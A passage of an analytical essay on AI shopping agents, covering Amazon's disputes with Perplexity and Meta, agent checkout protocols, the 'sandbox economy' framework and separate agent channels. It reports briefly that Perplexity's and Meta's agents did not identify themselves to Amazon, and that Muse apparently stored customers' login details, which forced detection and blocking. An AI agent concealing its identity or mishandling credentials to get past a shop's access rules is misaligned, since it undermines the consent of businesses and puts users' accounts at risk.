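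The court also worried that, under Amazon's argument, customers who used the assistant might be guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon's computers. The evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon's witnesses stated that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court found this harm rather abstract. The court was also unsure how far customers would hold the assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it.

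Smith stressed that the decision was narrow. It applied only to the facts then before the court, left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and allowed Amazon to regulate access through its terms of service. The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, now relying on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depended heavily on how the assistant worked, so new facts could change the outcome.

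By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to its store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

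Relying on contract law shifts the burden of the rule toward customers. They accepted the terms of service, so they may be the easiest people for Amazon to act against. They may also have trouble telling when they have broken the rule. Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address at checkout, while Amazon pointed to Perplexity's own description of it as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Many degrees of help lie between those two descriptions, and any line that separates customers from agents has to fall somewhere among them.

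### Security or competition

Amazon argues that shopping agents should act openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as food-delivery apps should with restaurants. Shops have good reasons to want this. They need to know who is responsible for a mistaken order, and an agent that handles passwords badly can put customers' accounts at risk.

Unlike a highway authority, which does not usually sell cars, Amazon sells AI agents of its own. According to Jones Day, Perplexity argued that the lawsuit was an attempt to suppress a competitor that threatened Amazon's income from advertising and from persuading customers to buy more. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the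 customer.

The two motives can lead to the same ban, so the ban alone does not show which matters more. A better test is whether the shop would admit a rival's agent that identified itself and handled passwords safely. If it would, the rule is about conduct. Refusing such an agent would deprive customers of a service without making them any safer.

### Checkout interfaces built for agents

A shop can also give agents a separate way to place orders. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard for this, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The agent sends the shop a list of items and a delivery address, and the shop replies with the total price and delivery options. Once the buyer approves, the agent passes on a payment credential that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop remains the seller and can refuse the order.

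This addresses some of Amazon's complaints. The shop knows that an agent is ordering, and the customer does not have to hand over a password or card number. A stolen payment credential is also worth much less if it works only once in one shop.

Giving agents a list of products and prices does not settle the commercial dispute, because an agent that receives one does not look at advertisements. Shops might respond by charging agents for access or offering them fewer products. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists unanswered questions, including how money will change hands, whether the large platforms will agree on rules, and whether shoppers want agents at all.

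### The sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues offer a general framework for such cases. They classify economies of AI agents by whether someone designed them or they emerged as people adopted agents, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. They expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident if no one intervenes. Agents would then take part in the existing economy, which is integration. A designed economy with a less permeable boundary would be segregated.

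The E-mini market in 2010 fits the first description well. Nobody had designed it as an economy for programs, and its problems spread to private investors within minutes. Moltbook is harder to classify because its founders intended it to be separate, but people, money and malicious text all crossed the boundary. The framework is more useful if one judges permeability by what crosses the boundary rather than by what the designers intended.

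Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing permeability by giving agents their own currency, so that a collapse in its value would do less damage to ordinary savings. They recognise that agents would still need to exchange it for ordinary money, and that someone would have to regulate those exchanges. The flash crash shows why regulation would be needed. The E-mini and the shares were different products traded in separate markets, but arbitrageurs passed selling pressure from one to the other because they could profit from the difference in price. Traders who could freely exchange agent money for dollars would have the same incentive. A daily limit on exchanges would slow them down, much as a trading pause does.

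Tomašev and colleagues point out that a sandbox's insulation also depends on how much of the whole economy passes through it. Hotels can ignore a day's failure if agents in the sandbox handle 1 per cent of bookings, but at half of bookings a failure would leave many rooms empty, however well the currencies are separated. A boundary that works early in the transition may therefore stop working as agents become common, even if nobody changes it.

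A boundary around AI agents also does not protect people from what happens inside it. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. In a separate market where agents bargain constantly, people with weaker assistants could lose a little on every purchase even while the market looked stable.

### Why permeability is hard to control

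Tomašev and colleagues regard changing permeability as a collective-action problem because it results from many people's choices. Everyone might gain from a common rule, but each has a reason to break it. Suppose ten shops would all prefer agents to identify themselves, and agents bring 100 orders a day. If every shop requires identification, each gets ten orders. If one shop drops the requirement and agents' makers prefer to stay anonymous, that shop could take all 100. The other nine would have reason to drop the requirement too.

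The cases support this only in part, because a single owner can do a great deal within its own venue. Amazon blocked Muse without waiting for other shops, perhaps because it is so large that customers will come anyway. The Chicago exchange stopped its own market instantly. Moltbook's operators could fix its most obvious failures, an open database and no limits on posting, without any collective agreement.

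Coordination becomes necessary when the boundary depends on other people's cooperation. Amazon could easily have recognised Perplexity's assistant if Perplexity had labelled it. Without a label, Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block it. The Chicago exchange could not pause trading in shares elsewhere, but regulators could. Regulators could also require agents to identify themselves in every shop.

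The strongest objection to segregating software agents comes from Tomašev and colleagues themselves, who write that a fully sealed agent economy "would be useless". A shopping agent, for example, could not buy anything if it had no access to shops. The objection does not apply to temporary tests, which let developers learn how agents behave before releasing them, and the framework allows for sealed testing in high-risk sectors. In a permanent system, designers have to choose what may cross the boundary, and they can block the dangerous part of an exchange while allowing the useful part. The pause in the E-mini blocked trades but let orders through, so buyers could return. The payment credential in a checkout interface allows one purchase without giving the agent access to the rest of the customer's money.

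### Separate channels for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent channels, which would separate agents' traffic from other digital traffic. A channel is narrower than a separate economy for agents because it governs only how agents reach a service, which they still share with people. If agents malfunction, an operator could slow or close the channel and keep the ordinary website open for people.

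A separate channel for agents only works if they use it. Perplexity's assistant could do everything on Amazon's ordinary pages that a customer could, and Perplexity had little reason to identify it to a shop that would then block it. Shops that want agents to use a separate channel have to make it better than the ordinary pages, for instance with faster responses or more reliable prices. Moltbook shows that the channel also needs to control whether people can enter it. Linking each agent to a responsible owner would help with both problems, but would somewhat reduce privacy for people who prefer to shop or post anonymously.

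A separate channel also leaves people and agents competing for the same goods. If a concert hall sells 1,000 tickets through a website and an agent channel, agents could buy most of them before people have finished typing. The hall could reserve 300 tickets for agents and 700 for people, but part of a reserved share can go unused, as with a reserved lane. If agents want only 100 tickets, then 200 seats stay empty while people go without. Releasing unsold tickets to everyone after a day would fill those seats, although agents would again be the quickest to buy them. A lottery among everyone who applied during that day would remove the advantage of speed, provided that each buyer gets only one entry, however many agents they use.
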